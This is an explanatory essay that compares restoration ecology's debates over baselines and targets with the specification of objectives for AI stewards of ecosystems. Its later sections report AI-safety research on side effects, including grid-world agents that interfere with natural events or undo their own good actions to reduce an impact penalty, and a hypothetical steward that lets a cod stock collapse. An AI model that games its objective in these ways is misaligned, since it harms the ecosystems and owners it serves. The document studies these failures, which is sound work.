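# Restoration targets in conservation science and the specification of flourishing for AI stewards

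## What is the dispute over restoration targets, and why does it bear on AI?

Restoration ecology is the study of how to repair damaged ecosystems. An ecosystem is the living things in a place, the soil, water and air they depend on, and the processes that connect them, such as the cycling of nutrients and the movement of water. The Society for Ecological Restoration, the field's main professional body, defines restoration as assisting the recovery of a degraded, damaged or destroyed ecosystem. The definition doesn't specify what the ecosystem should recover to, and ecologists have argued about that for decades. The argument now also matters to people who build AI systems, because anyone who puts such a system in charge of a forest or a fishery has to tell it what a good forest or fishery is.

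### One forest, three targets

Polynesian settlers were the first to alter lowland wet forests like those near Hilo, on the island of Hawaiʻi. Western colonists later used the land for farms and houses. Today native trees survive in scattered reserves, among plants that people brought to the islands. Some of these introduced plants are invasive, meaning they spread fast and crowd out other plants.

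For about a decade, a team that included Susan Cordell of the US Forest Service and Rebecca Ostertag of the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo tried to restore an all-native forest. According to Sherwood (2019), in *UH Hilo ecologists win medal for provocative native forest restoration research*, they cleared invasive plants from plots ten metres square and kept weeding, expecting native seedlings to fill the gaps. Cordell, Ostertag and colleagues (2016), in *Quandaries of a decade-long restoration experiment trying to reduce invasive species*, reported that native species recovered little and that the clearing had let in new combinations of non-native ones. They concluded that a manager in this position must either keep weeding for ever or accept that some ecosystems will not return to an all-native state.

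So the team changed the target. They had found that the native community lacked fast-growing trees with large leaves, whose shade keeps invasive seedlings down. In a new experiment, which Nautilus' *Ecologists Can’t Beat Invasive Species, So They’re Joining Them* dates to January 2014, they left four plots alone, cleared sixteen others, and planted those with mixtures of native species and non-invasive introduced species. *Enhancing Aboveground Carbon Storage and Invasion Resistance through Restoration* (Rayome, Ostertag and Cordell, 2018) describes extra carbon storage as a deliberate aim of the planting. Ostertag told Sherwood that after five years the canopy was starting to close and the weeding had dropped. This is one founder's impression, given in an interview, and it describes success at a different task from the one that had failed. Ostertag would not recommend the method everywhere,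 because it has less to offer at higher elevations, where native plants still dominate.

Another ecologist might leave the forest to its new mix of species, and some evidence supports doing so. In *Novel forests maintain ecosystem processes after the decline of native tree species*, Mascaro, Hughes and Schnitzer (2012) concluded that basic processes can continue after dramatic losses of native diversity, provided that introduced species fill some simple roles. But the choice is hard to reverse. In an earlier survey, *Limited native plant regeneration in novel, exotic-dominated forests on Hawai’i*, Mascaro, Becklund and colleagues (2008) found that native plants were largely unable to colonise such forests. Most natives in the understory were survivors from before the invasion.

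More fieldwork would inform these choices, but people would still have to make them. *Restoring to the future* (Burnett, Ticktin and colleagues, 2018) compared unrestored forest with two restoration scenarios, one historical and one mixing native and introduced plants, in Limahuli Valley, a 400-hectare preserve on the island of Kauaʻi. The mixed forest came out best overall at moderate cost, and it scored higher on cultural value and on resilience to disturbances such as hurricanes. But the preserve's managers had chosen the measures of success. Ticktin told the University of Hawaiʻi that the most endangered species still need the more expensive kinds of restoration somewhere in the landscape. A manager who cared mainly about those species could accept every figure in the study and still reject the mixed forest.

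The terms target, baseline and indicator are central to this dispute. A target is the state, or range of states, that a project tries to reach. A baseline is the state or course of events with which someone compares a system's present condition. A project's baseline can differ from its target. The Hilo team, for example, can measure how far its plots have moved from the old native forest without trying to restore that forest. Choosing a baseline can also be difficult. Pellatt (2018) asked whether to judge the Garry oak ecosystems of western Canada by their make-up when the protected area was founded, by Indigenous land use, or with climate change in view. An indicator is a measured quantity that stands in for a condition nobody can measure directly. At Hilo, the indicators for the health of the forest include hours of weeding, plant growth and leaf litter.

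### From prairies to moving targets

The early American projects had an easier time choosing a target. In the mid-1930s, botanists at the University of Wisconsin, with crews from the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression-era work programme, began planting prairie grasses and flowers on old farmland in Madison. Settlers had ploughed up most of the tallgrass prairie over the previous century, but there were remnants to copy, and success meant getting the plants back.

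Some of that confidence lasted for decades. In *Restoration's Ambition*, Eric Higgs, a professor of environmental studies at the University of Victoria and a former chair of the Society for Ecological Restoration, suggests 2003 as the peak of what he calls classical restoration, when practitioners expected damaged places to recover their earlier condition. He chose the year his own book on restoration came out, and concedes that he cannot really know. By then, after a decade with several definitions of restoration in circulation, the Society had settled on one and included it in a primer that listed nine attributes of a restored ecosystem.

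The past then became harder to use as a target. From the mid-2000s, researchers began to publish on how a warming climate would affect restoration by shifting temperature and rainfall and leaving some species unable to live in their usual habitats. Higgs recalls that a large panel at a joint meeting of two ecological societies in 2007 discussed whether history could still guide restoration at all. Meanwhile, practitioners were reporting failures on land where excess nutrients or salt had changed the soil, and introduced species caused similar problems. Hobbs, Higgs and James Harris (2009) noted that ecologists had long expected invasion and environmental change to produce new combinations of species, but had only recently begun to stress how much this mattered. Places that people have altered too much to return to their earlier state in practice became known as "novel ecosystems".

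Opponents thought the idea of novel ecosystems gave restorers permission to stop trying. In a 2014 critique in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, cited by Nautilus, some called the concept ill-defined and warned that it could weaken support for restoration projects. Higgs is not neutral, since he helped write the first full synthesis on novel ecosystems, but he reports the objection without dismissing it. He also took a side in a later dispute, one familiar to anyone who has tried to write instructions for a machine. In 2016 the Society published international standards for restoration. Higgs and other critics objected that these put numbers on qualitative outcomes, set performance standards that were hard to justify, and marginalised social and cultural engagement. They wanted general principles, which leave room for judgement. The second edition, published in 2019, added eight principles.

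Higgs illustrates a moving reference with photographs taken from one spot in Jasper National Park, in the Canadian Rockies. A surveyor took the first in 1915. By 1998 forest had filled in much of the view and the town had changed. By 2019 an outbreak of mountain pine beetle had turned trees red. It isn't obvious which photograph, if any, a restorer should work from.

### What an AI steward would be told

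An AI steward is an AI system with continuing responsibility for the condition of a complex system and some power to act on it. That system might be a watershed, or perhaps one day a city. The steward's specification defines what it should achieve and avoid, and can be written as instructions or as a mathematical function.

The mathematical form is the easier one to see through. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error that Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, set out for ecologists. The program, or agent, observes the state of an environment, usually a simulation, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A person writes the rule that computes this number, and that rule is the reward function. Over thousands or millions of steps,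 training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. The product is a policy, which gives an action for each observation. In symbols, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for action a in state s at time t, γ is a discount factor (at most 1) that can make later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance events. Whatever the designer wants has to get into r. If the designer wants native birds and r counts tonnes of carbon, nothing in the sum refers to birds, and training has no other way of finding out about them.

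Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tried the method on two simulated problems. One was a fishery in which the agent set a quota each year and the reward was the catch, with later catches discounted. The optimal rule, which mathematicians worked out long ago, is to fish only when the stock exceeds a certain size and then to catch all of the excess. The agent had no access to the population model, yet over 100 simulated runs its total reward was indistinguishable from the best possible. It also left slightly more fish than the optimal rule does. A conservationist may like that, but it was not part of the agent's objective, in which fish left in the water counted only as future catch. The researchers then applied the policy to real stock figures for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. It recommended much lower quotas than the historical catches over most of the period, and closing the fishery once the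 stock had fallen far enough. It is unknown whether the hake would have recovered under this policy.

The other problem was an ecosystem close to a tipping point. Its surroundings worsened a little each year, as under a warming climate, and it collapsed to a poor state once the pressure passed 0.215 on the model's arbitrary scale. To restore it, a manager had to reduce the pressure to 0.165, well below the level that had caused the collapse, a property ecologists call hysteresis. The reward at each step was in effect bX − cA², a benefit proportional to the ecosystem's condition, X, minus a penalty that rose with the square of the conservation effort, A. For comparison, the researchers used a rule of thumb that exactly cancelled each year's decline. That rule kept the ecosystem so close to the tipping point that random shocks eventually caused a collapse in most runs. The agent made a large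 effort at the start, moved the ecosystem a little further from the tipping point, and was ahead on average reward by about the 200th step.

However, when an ecosystem was at or very near zero, the trained policy was to do nothing. The ecosystem fell that far in three of the 100 runs. Nobody wrote a rule for when to abandon an ecosystem; it emerged from training on b and c, the two numbers that set the value of a healthy ecosystem relative to the effort. The rule may not be the right answer even to the problem as posed, because this version has no known exact solution and the researchers say their policy could be improved. The Hilo team also weighed cost against accomplishment when they gave up on an all-native forest, but they did so knowingly and published their reasons.

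This can happen even if the agent misunderstands nothing. Suppose someone rewarded an agent for the productivity of a Hawaiian forest on poor soil. Mascaro, Hughes and Schnitzer found that introduced nitrogen-fixing trees, which draw nitrogen from the air and enrich the soil, had the strongest effect on how such forests function. A policy of planting more of them could score very well. If native plants then failed to come back, as the 2008 survey suggests they might, the score would not reflect the loss. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues themselves ask what happens if the chosen objective turns out to cause damage.

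A steward built today would probably run on a large language model and take its instructions in ordinary English. Reynolds, Beery and colleagues (2024) note in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* that such models already drive agents that can sense their environment, make decisions and act. This removes one difficulty, since a language model can interpret the word "forest" using a good deal of information that no reward function contains. It helps less with the word "well", because ecologists who have read the same literature disagree about what a healthy forest at Hilo would be, and a model trained on that literature has no agreed meaning to recover. The steward will still act on some interpretation, and its owner may not find out which until the trees are planted.

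### What AI does in conservation now

These questions mostly concern AI systems that nobody has yet put in charge of anything. In *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023) divide conservation management into understanding the world, acting in it and evaluating the results. They found that AI was used most often for monitoring, where it identifies animals in photographs or maps land cover from satellite images. It can also help with planning, such as deciding where to send ranger patrols.

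*Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from analysing old data to guiding operations as they happen, with language models summarising evidence and agents automating parts of the analysis. Most of the products it surveys are still detections, trends, alerts or rankings for a person to use. Its main example is the British Bat Survey. Volunteers put out sound recorders, the BatDetect2 algorithm identifies species from their calls, ecologists check the doubtful identifications, and the results feed into national population trends. The survey's organisers do not use the detections for enforcement. In a blog post about the study, *Can AI improve decision-making in applied ecology?* (The Applied Ecologist, 2026), the team describe AI as a tool alongside human expertise rather than "the sole commander".

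The simulated management that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tried in 2021 comes closer to stewardship, and scholars have gone further by proposing an autonomous "wildness creator" that would tend a landscape without people. A bat detector can do its job while ecologists disagree about what a landscape is for, but each planting or quota a steward chooses favours one answer over another. Xu and colleagues list "what counts as conserved" among the things managers have to define, and they treat it as a matter of choosing metrics, but at Hilo settling that question took ten years of weeding and a change of mind.

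A human manager can start work on a vague instruction because the manager can notice that it is failing, argue about it with colleagues and take responsibility for the change. An AI steward with the Hilo team's original target in its reward function might have gone on weeding indefinitely. If the function had also included a term for cost, the steward might have stopped at a point that no one had knowingly chosen. Whoever writes the instruction has to work out what people must decide before an AI steward can carry out "keep this system well", and what they can safely leave open.

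## Which past state should count as the baseline?

Before a steward starts work, people have to decide which past state it should compare the present with, and most places have several to choose from. An invented but realistic example is a stretch of shortgrass prairie in eastern Colorado where cattle, pronghorn and a few stray horses now graze.

| Baseline | Large animals on the site | What a manager would conclude |
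|---|---|---|
| Start of monitoring, say 1985 | Cattle, pronghorn | Little is missing; hold grazing steady |
| Before industry, about 1800 | Bison, wolves, pronghorn, horses | Bring back bison and wolves; keep the horses |
| Before European settlement, about 1490 | Bison, wolves, pronghorn | Bring back bison and wolves; remove the horses |
| Late Pleistocene, about 13,000 years ago | Mammoths, camels, horses, large cats | Most of the big animals are missing; look for stand-ins |

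Spanish colonists brought horses to North America from the 1500s, so a manager using a 1490 baseline would treat them as non-native. But wild horses had evolved there and died out around the end of the last ice age, so under the oldest baseline they are a native species that has returned. Their different baselines could lead the four managers to give different orders even if they agreed on every fact about the horses.

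### The case for going back 13,000 years

Josh Donlan and eleven colleagues argued for the oldest baseline in a 2005 *Nature* commentary, *Re-wilding North America*. Most of the continent's large animals disappeared within a few thousand years of people's arrival, and hunting probably contributed. Donlan's group proposed bringing in living relatives as substitutes. They would begin with uncontroversial species such as the Bolson tortoise, which survives in a small part of Mexico, and might eventually put cheetahs, elephants and lions in large fenced reserves. They argued that big herbivores and predators shape their ecosystems, and that the reserves would give threatened African and Asian species a second home. In a longer paper the next year, they also criticized the benchmark American conservationists usually use, Columbus's landfall in 1492. The continent had lost most of its large animals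 long before then.

Dustin Rubenstein and colleagues replied in *Pleistocene Park* (2006) that an African elephant is not a mammoth, and that the plants and animals of the plains have had 13,000 years to change without mammoths. They argued that introduced animals might disrupt existing ecosystems, and that the money would do more good if spent on living species in or near their own ranges. These are strong objections to releasing elephants, but much weaker reasons to use 1492 as the baseline. A manager can accept that mammoths are missing from Colorado, and that people may be partly to blame, without concluding that anyone should replace them.

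### How a baseline moves by itself

In his one-page essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how his profession's baseline had shifted without anyone deciding to change it. Each generation of fisheries scientists took as normal the stocks and species it found at the start of its career, and measured decline from there. By the time the next generation arrived, stocks had fallen further, and the lower level became the new normal. If a stock shrinks by 30 per cent during each of four successive careers, each scientist will report a loss of 30 per cent, but the stock will have fallen by 76 per cent in total (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76).

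Pauly wanted his colleagues to treat old anecdotes as data. He gave the example of a colleague's grandfather, who fished the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets, which annoyed him because he had no market for them. Pauly later extended his claim about fisheries scientists to everyone, writing in The Solutions Journal that every generation judges change against the world as it was when they first became aware of it.

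Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues measured the effect in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). They interviewed 108 fishers of three generations in 11 Mexican fishing communities and asked which species and fishing sites had been depleted. The oldest fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as the youngest. When asked about their best day's catch of Gulf grouper, a very large reef fish, old fishers reported up to 25 times as many fish as young fishers did. Few of the young fishers realised that the big species had ever been common, though people who remembered them still lived in the same villages.

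Some of that gap exists because older fishers have had more chances at a big catch, and because people exaggerate their catches as they retell them. These biases are real, though they can't easily explain a factor of 25. Sarah Papworth and colleagues tried to tighten the test in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). They argued that researchers need independent evidence that the ecosystem changed, and must check that people's perceptions fit it. They also distinguished young people who never knew the earlier state from older people who have forgotten it. Asking older people can help a manager correct the first problem but not the second.

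### People in the "pristine" past

Choosing an earlier baseline corrects for short memories, but it tempts people to look for a time when nobody had touched the land. The geographer William Denevan argued in *The Pristine Myth* (1992) that the Americas were not untouched in 1492. He estimated that about 54 million people lived there. They had cleared and thinned forests, extended grasslands, and built fields, roads, towns and earthworks. By 1650 the population had fallen by about nine-tenths, largely through introduced disease, and vegetation grew back over much of what people had made. Denevan concluded that the human presence was probably less visible in 1750 than in 1492. Some of the wilderness that later settlers admired had therefore been managed by people before the population collapsed.

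In *The Trouble with Wilderness* (1995), the environmental historian William Cronon argued that Americans created their uninhabited parks partly by removing the inhabitants, and that the wilderness ideal of nature without people gives no guidance on how people should live in it. Michael-Shawn Fletcher and colleagues went further in *Indigenous knowledge and the shackles of wilderness* (2021), arguing that conservationists who exclude Indigenous people in the name of wilderness have damaged the landscapes they meant to protect.

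Burning is the best test of these claims because it leaves a physical record. In *The loss of an indigenous constructed landscape following British invasion of Australia* (2021), Fletcher, Hall and Alexandra examined pollen, charcoal and tree rings from the Surrey Hills in Tasmania. Aboriginal people had used fire to keep grassland open there for a very long time. After the British invasion the burning stopped, and cool temperate rainforest began to spread into the grass. A steward would record this change as recovery if its baseline were land without human influence, but as the loss of a grassland that conservationists now value if its baseline were the vegetation of 1800.

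The Tasmanian result does not hold everywhere. In *Conservation implications of limited Native American impacts in pre-contact New England*, Wyatt Oswald and colleagues (2020) compared lake sediments with archaeological records and found mostly closed, old forest before Europeans arrived. They concluded that colonial farmers created the region's open land. Critics answered that lake sediments are a poor record of small local fires. Although the general idea of untouched nature is a myth, it would be a mistake to assume that people tended every landscape, so a manager needs evidence for the site in question.

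Gann, McDonald and colleagues (2019) take much the same view in *International Principles and Standards for the Practice of Ecological Restoration*, the second edition of the Society for Ecological Restoration's standards. They call the extent of human modification "variable and often unclear", and they count grassland that people maintained by burning as a native ecosystem if its species and physical features match those of naturally fire-maintained savanna. A lack of burning can itself damage such land. Old European hay meadows also qualify, but places that consist mainly of non-native species or depend on fertiliser do not. Under this rule, the baseline can include ecosystems shaped by people only if they resemble something nature produces. Whether outside ecologists have the standing to set that condition is a separate dispute.

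### A range instead of a date

Ecologists have a technical answer to the complaint that any single date is arbitrary. They measure how much the system varied over a long period and call the result the historical range of variability. Suppose scars in old trees show that fires returned to a pine forest every 5 to 25 years between 1500 and 1850. A manager can then aim for any interval within that range, rather than reproduce the pattern of a particular year such as 1720. A forest that has gone a century without fire is well outside the range. Researchers estimate such ranges for the size of forest patches, the share of old trees or the height of floods, and use simulations to fill gaps in the record.

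This avoids false precision, since no ecosystem stayed fixed at its 1490 values. But the choice of period is still arbitrary. A period that includes a long drought gives a wider range than one without, so more of today's conditions count as normal. In a standard account, *Overview of the use of natural variability concepts in managing ecological systems* (1999), Peter Landres, Penelope Morgan and Frederick Swanson accepted that the period and area must suit the manager's stated goal. They also defined the conditions of interest as relatively unaffected by people, so Denevan's objection applies to this method as well. A warming climate may also take a forest outside its historical range, however well people manage it.

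### How the restoration standards build a reference model

The reference model goes further and stops treating the past as the target at all. Gann and colleagues define it as the condition the ecosystem would be in had degradation not occurred, with expected future change taken into account, and they say outright that it "does not represent a condition in the past". History becomes evidence for an estimate. (They use "baseline" more narrowly than most people do, for the state of the site when restoration starts. The Convention on Biological Diversity uses the same word for the state before the damage, so two parties to a contract could agree on a baseline and mean opposite ends of the project.)

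The work begins with an inventory of the species on the site, the state of the soil and water, and the threats to them. The team then asks whether conditions still suit the ecosystem that people damaged. If they don't, the team asks whether anyone can and should reverse the change. If not, it considers whether a different native ecosystem would suit the site. Where recovery is doubtful but highly desirable, the standard advice is to try treatments on a small area first.

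Next the team surveys several reference sites, which are places that resemble the project site but have suffered little damage. It needs several because any one of them holds only a fraction of the possible species and probably isn't typical. In regions with few intact sites, fenced military land or demilitarised zones may show how an ecosystem recovers when people leave it alone. The team also uses indirect evidence, such as pollen in sediments, growth rings that record drought and fire, seeds that rodents stored in caves, old photographs, paintings, diaries and land surveys, and the knowledge of local and Indigenous people. Each source has biases, and few ecosystems have a fully known history, so an ecologist who knows the region has to fill gaps by judgement and adjust for changes in climate and soil since the records were made. A site may need several models if it is large or varied,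 or if it could develop in more than one direction.

The finished model describes six attributes, and the team scores the site from one to five stars on each, according to how closely it matches the model.

| Attribute | One star | Five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of threats, such as overuse or invasive species | Deterioration has stopped and the site has secure management | All threats under a high degree of control |
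| Physical conditions of soil, water and landform | Gross problems, such as excess salt or nitrogen, are fixed | Very similar to the reference and able to sustain its species indefinitely |
| Species composition | About 2% of the reference's native species | Over 80%, with no known threat on site from undesirable species |
| Structural diversity, such as layers of vegetation and levels of the food web | One layer at most | All layers, with complex spatial patterns and food webs |
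| Ecosystem function, such as growth and nutrient cycling | Soil and water could support functions later | Functions close in on the reference, and the site has withstood the return of disturbances such as fire |
| External exchanges of species, genes, water and fire | Someone has identified the possible links | Exchanges very similar to the reference, with long-term joint management |

For species, the steps in between are roughly 10, 25 and 60 per cent. A team can calculate scores from response ratios, which divide the mean value of a measurement at the site by its value in the reference model. It must cite the monitoring data behind any stars it reports. Different attributes can earn different scores. Gann and colleagues say the stars do not rate practitioners or the worth of a project, because some sites could never reach five. A team that expects only partial recovery may also set a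 target that falls short of the model, leaving species out or including non-native stand-ins, as the Hilo team did.

All of this depends on the reference sites, and Gann and colleagues warn that a site may look undamaged while missing important species or functions. If every remnant of Colorado prairie has lost its wolves, a model built from those remnants may leave wolves out, and a restored site could earn five stars without them. The standards seem to contain a small example of this problem in their hypothetical project to restore Garry oak woodland, a meadow and a lake in British Columbia. The example covers human history well, including how First Nations kept the meadows clear to grow camas, a wildflower with edible bulbs. But the description of the healthy lake includes smallmouth bass and pumpkinseed sunfish, eastern fish that people introduced to the province.

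The Society published the third edition on 23 June 2026, according to Mongabay's *Updated standards make the case for restoration* (2026). Gann, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *International principles and standards for the practice of ecological restoration. Third edition*, keep the eight principles, sharpen the definition of restoration to stress the recovery of native ecosystems, add zero-star baselines and put more numbers into the five-star scale. The added numbers go against the complaint by Higgs and others that the first edition quantified matters of quality. Gann told Mongabay that avoiding collateral damage is no longer enough and that projects now have to produce recovery. Gann also stressed that the standards don't include instructions for restoring a mangrove or a grassland, which still takes local knowledge.

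### Inferring the target from what is already there

One proposal from AI research seems to avoid the choice of a past state. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so an agent that arrives in such a place can learn what they want by looking around. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been walking about the room for some time, so she must have been stepping around it and presumably cares about it.

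The method turns this into a calculation. It describes each state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = θ·f(s). It also assumes that Alice usually picks actions that serve this reward, with some randomness. Then for any set of weights θ one can work out how likely the room was to end up in the state the robot sees, s₀, by adding up every history that leads there:

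p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

The algorithm searches for the weights that make this probability highest. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, many of the likely histories would end with a broken vase, so an intact vase is evidence for weights that penalise breakage. The robot then acts on a mixture of these inferred weights and its instructions.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. The robot reached the door without touching the vase. In another world it had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and harvested more. An agent that penalises change would have left the apples alone. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase then gave no information about her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it was unsure where Alice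 had started, because some of the possible routes then passed the vase.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar case, in which a robot finds an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and infers that it should keep off the carpet. The inference is sound in a room where people could have spoiled the carpet and had time to, but didn't.

In a degraded system the same reasoning gives bad answers. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) concede that if Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to tidy it, nobody can tell from the room how clean he wants it. They extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movement, and a model cheetah learned to balance on one leg, with some falls, from a single snapshot. But the snapshots came from a program already trained to perform the skill, and no such expert produced the present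 state of the North Atlantic. The method also assumes that one person produced the state, whereas many people act on any real environment and constrain one another. A bay can lose its cod even if every skipper wanted to keep them, because no skipper could stop the others from fishing.

Telling the agent about the past may not repair this. The method needs an estimate of the state from which people started, so somebody still has to choose a baseline, and even an accurate one could make matters worse. In the apple world, the algorithm was told that the basket had started empty, and it gave a positive weight to apples in the basket and a negative weight to apples on the trees. In a world with a battery-powered toy train, a battery had gone, and the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also disliked batteries, since it could hardly tell the two preferences apart. If the same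 algorithm is given a bay that was full of cod in 1900 and is nearly empty now, after a century of landings, it may well infer that people like cod on the quay and dislike them in the sea.

Shah and colleagues note that the inferred weights also usually favour a state close to the one the robot found, which will conflict with any instruction to change it. If a steward is told to restore the cod, part of its own objective will favour leaving the bay empty. It will treat the bay it found on arrival as the baseline, much as Pauly's fisheries scientists do with the stocks they find at the start of their careers. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot might report such conflicts to Alice and ask what to do, which seems much safer than averaging the inferred preference with the instruction.

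They raise a deeper limit with the example of oxygen. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of what they do, so the method would never learn that they want it. The same is true of much of what people value in a wild ecosystem. The method should work better on land that people shaped by burning, because the land's condition reflects their choices. But an agent arriving on the Surrey Hills today would find rainforest spreading into the grass and attribute this to the present owners' wishes, when it began because the people who burned the grass had gone.

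## What should a steward's effect be measured against?

A restoration target sets the long-term goal, but judging what a steward did in a given year requires comparing the result with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the owners of a depleted bay agree that it should one day hold as many cod as it did in 1900, and they put an AI steward in charge. In the first year, the stock falls by 5 per cent. That is a failure compared with the target or the Previous year, but the steward did well if a warm summer would have cut the stock by 20 per cent without its work. Someone has to decide which alternative to use for this comparison.

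Conservationists often leave this undecided. Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, observed that people tend to count recovery after a conservation project as success and further decline as failure. In effect they compare the region with its condition on the day the project began, although it might have recovered or declined anyway. People often judge a protected tropical forest by the trees still standing, when the protection achieved only the difference between those trees and the ones that would have survived without it. (Bull and colleagues keep the word "baseline" for a fixed past state and call the might-have-been a counterfactual. AI researchers call both of them baselines.)

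### Putting a price on side effects

AI researchers met the same question while trying to prevent side effects, meaning damage that an agent does on the way to its goal because nobody mentioned it in the reward function. A designer can't list every vase in the house. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general remedy, the impact penalty. At each step the agent receives

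r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the ordinary task reward, s is the state that follows the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is the price of each unit of departure.

They preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible acts. An agent under a strict ban would never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the time saved by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

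The designer still has to choose s′ and d. Krakovna and colleagues treated these as separate choices and built a small grid world to show the fault each bad choice produces.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. To test it, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant on a grid. A dish moves along a conveyor belt, one square for each action the agent takes, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. Under two of the three penalties they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt to avoid being penalized, a behavior they call interference.

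A steward with this baseline would have a reason to block natural change. If it had started managing the landscape in Jasper National Park in 1915, it would have been penalized for every tree that grew into the open ground and every tree that the beetles killed. It could reduce the penalty by felling the young trees and spraying the beetles, whether or not anybody wanted that. A fixed baseline can also be too lenient. Bull and colleagues point out that where wildlife is already recovering, a manager can spend nothing on conservation and still show no loss since the starting date.

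Designers can avoid interference by using the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But this baseline can cause a different problem. In another grid world, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent is penalized at every step after the rescue for the vase being whole. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent learned to lift the vase off, collect the points and put it back on the belt to break. AI researchers call this offsetting, but conservationists use that word for something else, so "undoing" is clearer here.

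The same problem arises in the bay if its cod would have disappeared without help. The inaction baseline is then a bay without cod, and the penalty rises with every fish the steward saves. If the steward received its task reward only once, for lifting the stock above some level, it could gain by letting the stock collapse afterward, because that would lower the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to stop the agent from undoing what it has done. It compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing for that step. The agent is therefore penalized only once for each action. After it rescues the vase, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back on the belt doesn't reduce the penalty.

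This baseline needs a correction for delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. So the designer simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one after it takes the action and one after it skips the action, and penalizes the agent for the difference between them.

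The weakness of the stepwise baseline is that it includes past damage. Suppose a steward drains a marsh to meet a water quota. The penalty applies on the day it opens the ditch. From the next day the drained marsh is the baseline, so the penalty gives the steward no reason to close the ditch. The earlier state drops out of the comparison after one step, whereas the fisheries scientists Pauly described lost sight of earlier stocks over a generation.

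In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss a household version. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. They argue that an agent should undo things it did only as a means, such as opening the door, but not the purpose of its task, such as saving a vase. None of the baselines they reviewed distinguishes the two cases, and they call for a new one that does.

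Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest considering how much time has passed since the effect occurred. An agent that soon reverses its own temporary effects will usually do little harm, and often some good. Reversing something done long ago is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, removing a dam a year after construction may be a simple repair, but after eighty years there may be a town on the former flood plain.

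Turner and colleagues also describe the assumption behind each baseline. The starting state makes sense if the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. Inaction makes sense if the processes then under way were leading somewhere good, and stepwise inaction makes sense if people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. In an overfished bay, the first two assumptions are false. The third may be true, since fishers do adjust, but their adjustments won't bring back the cod.

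### How far is too far?

The designer also has to choose d, the measure of departure. The obvious choice is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᵣᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γᵣ = 1 the distance stops mattering, and R is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is then 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of returning to the baseline.

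Unreachability reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Similarly, a steward that had caused one extinction could cause others without further penalty.

Relative reachability corrects this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, and averaging the losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ), summed over all states x

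where |S| is the number of states. Suppose a valley could be in ten possible conditions, and the steward could have brought about all of them if it had left the marsh alone. If only six are still possible after it drains the marsh, the undiscounted measure is 4/10, or 0.4. A worse act that left only two would score 0.8.

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their attainable utility measure takes a set of reward functions and asks how well the agent could do on each one. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use for comparison, it is

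d(s; s′) = (1/|R|) Σ | Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s) |, summed over the reward functions r

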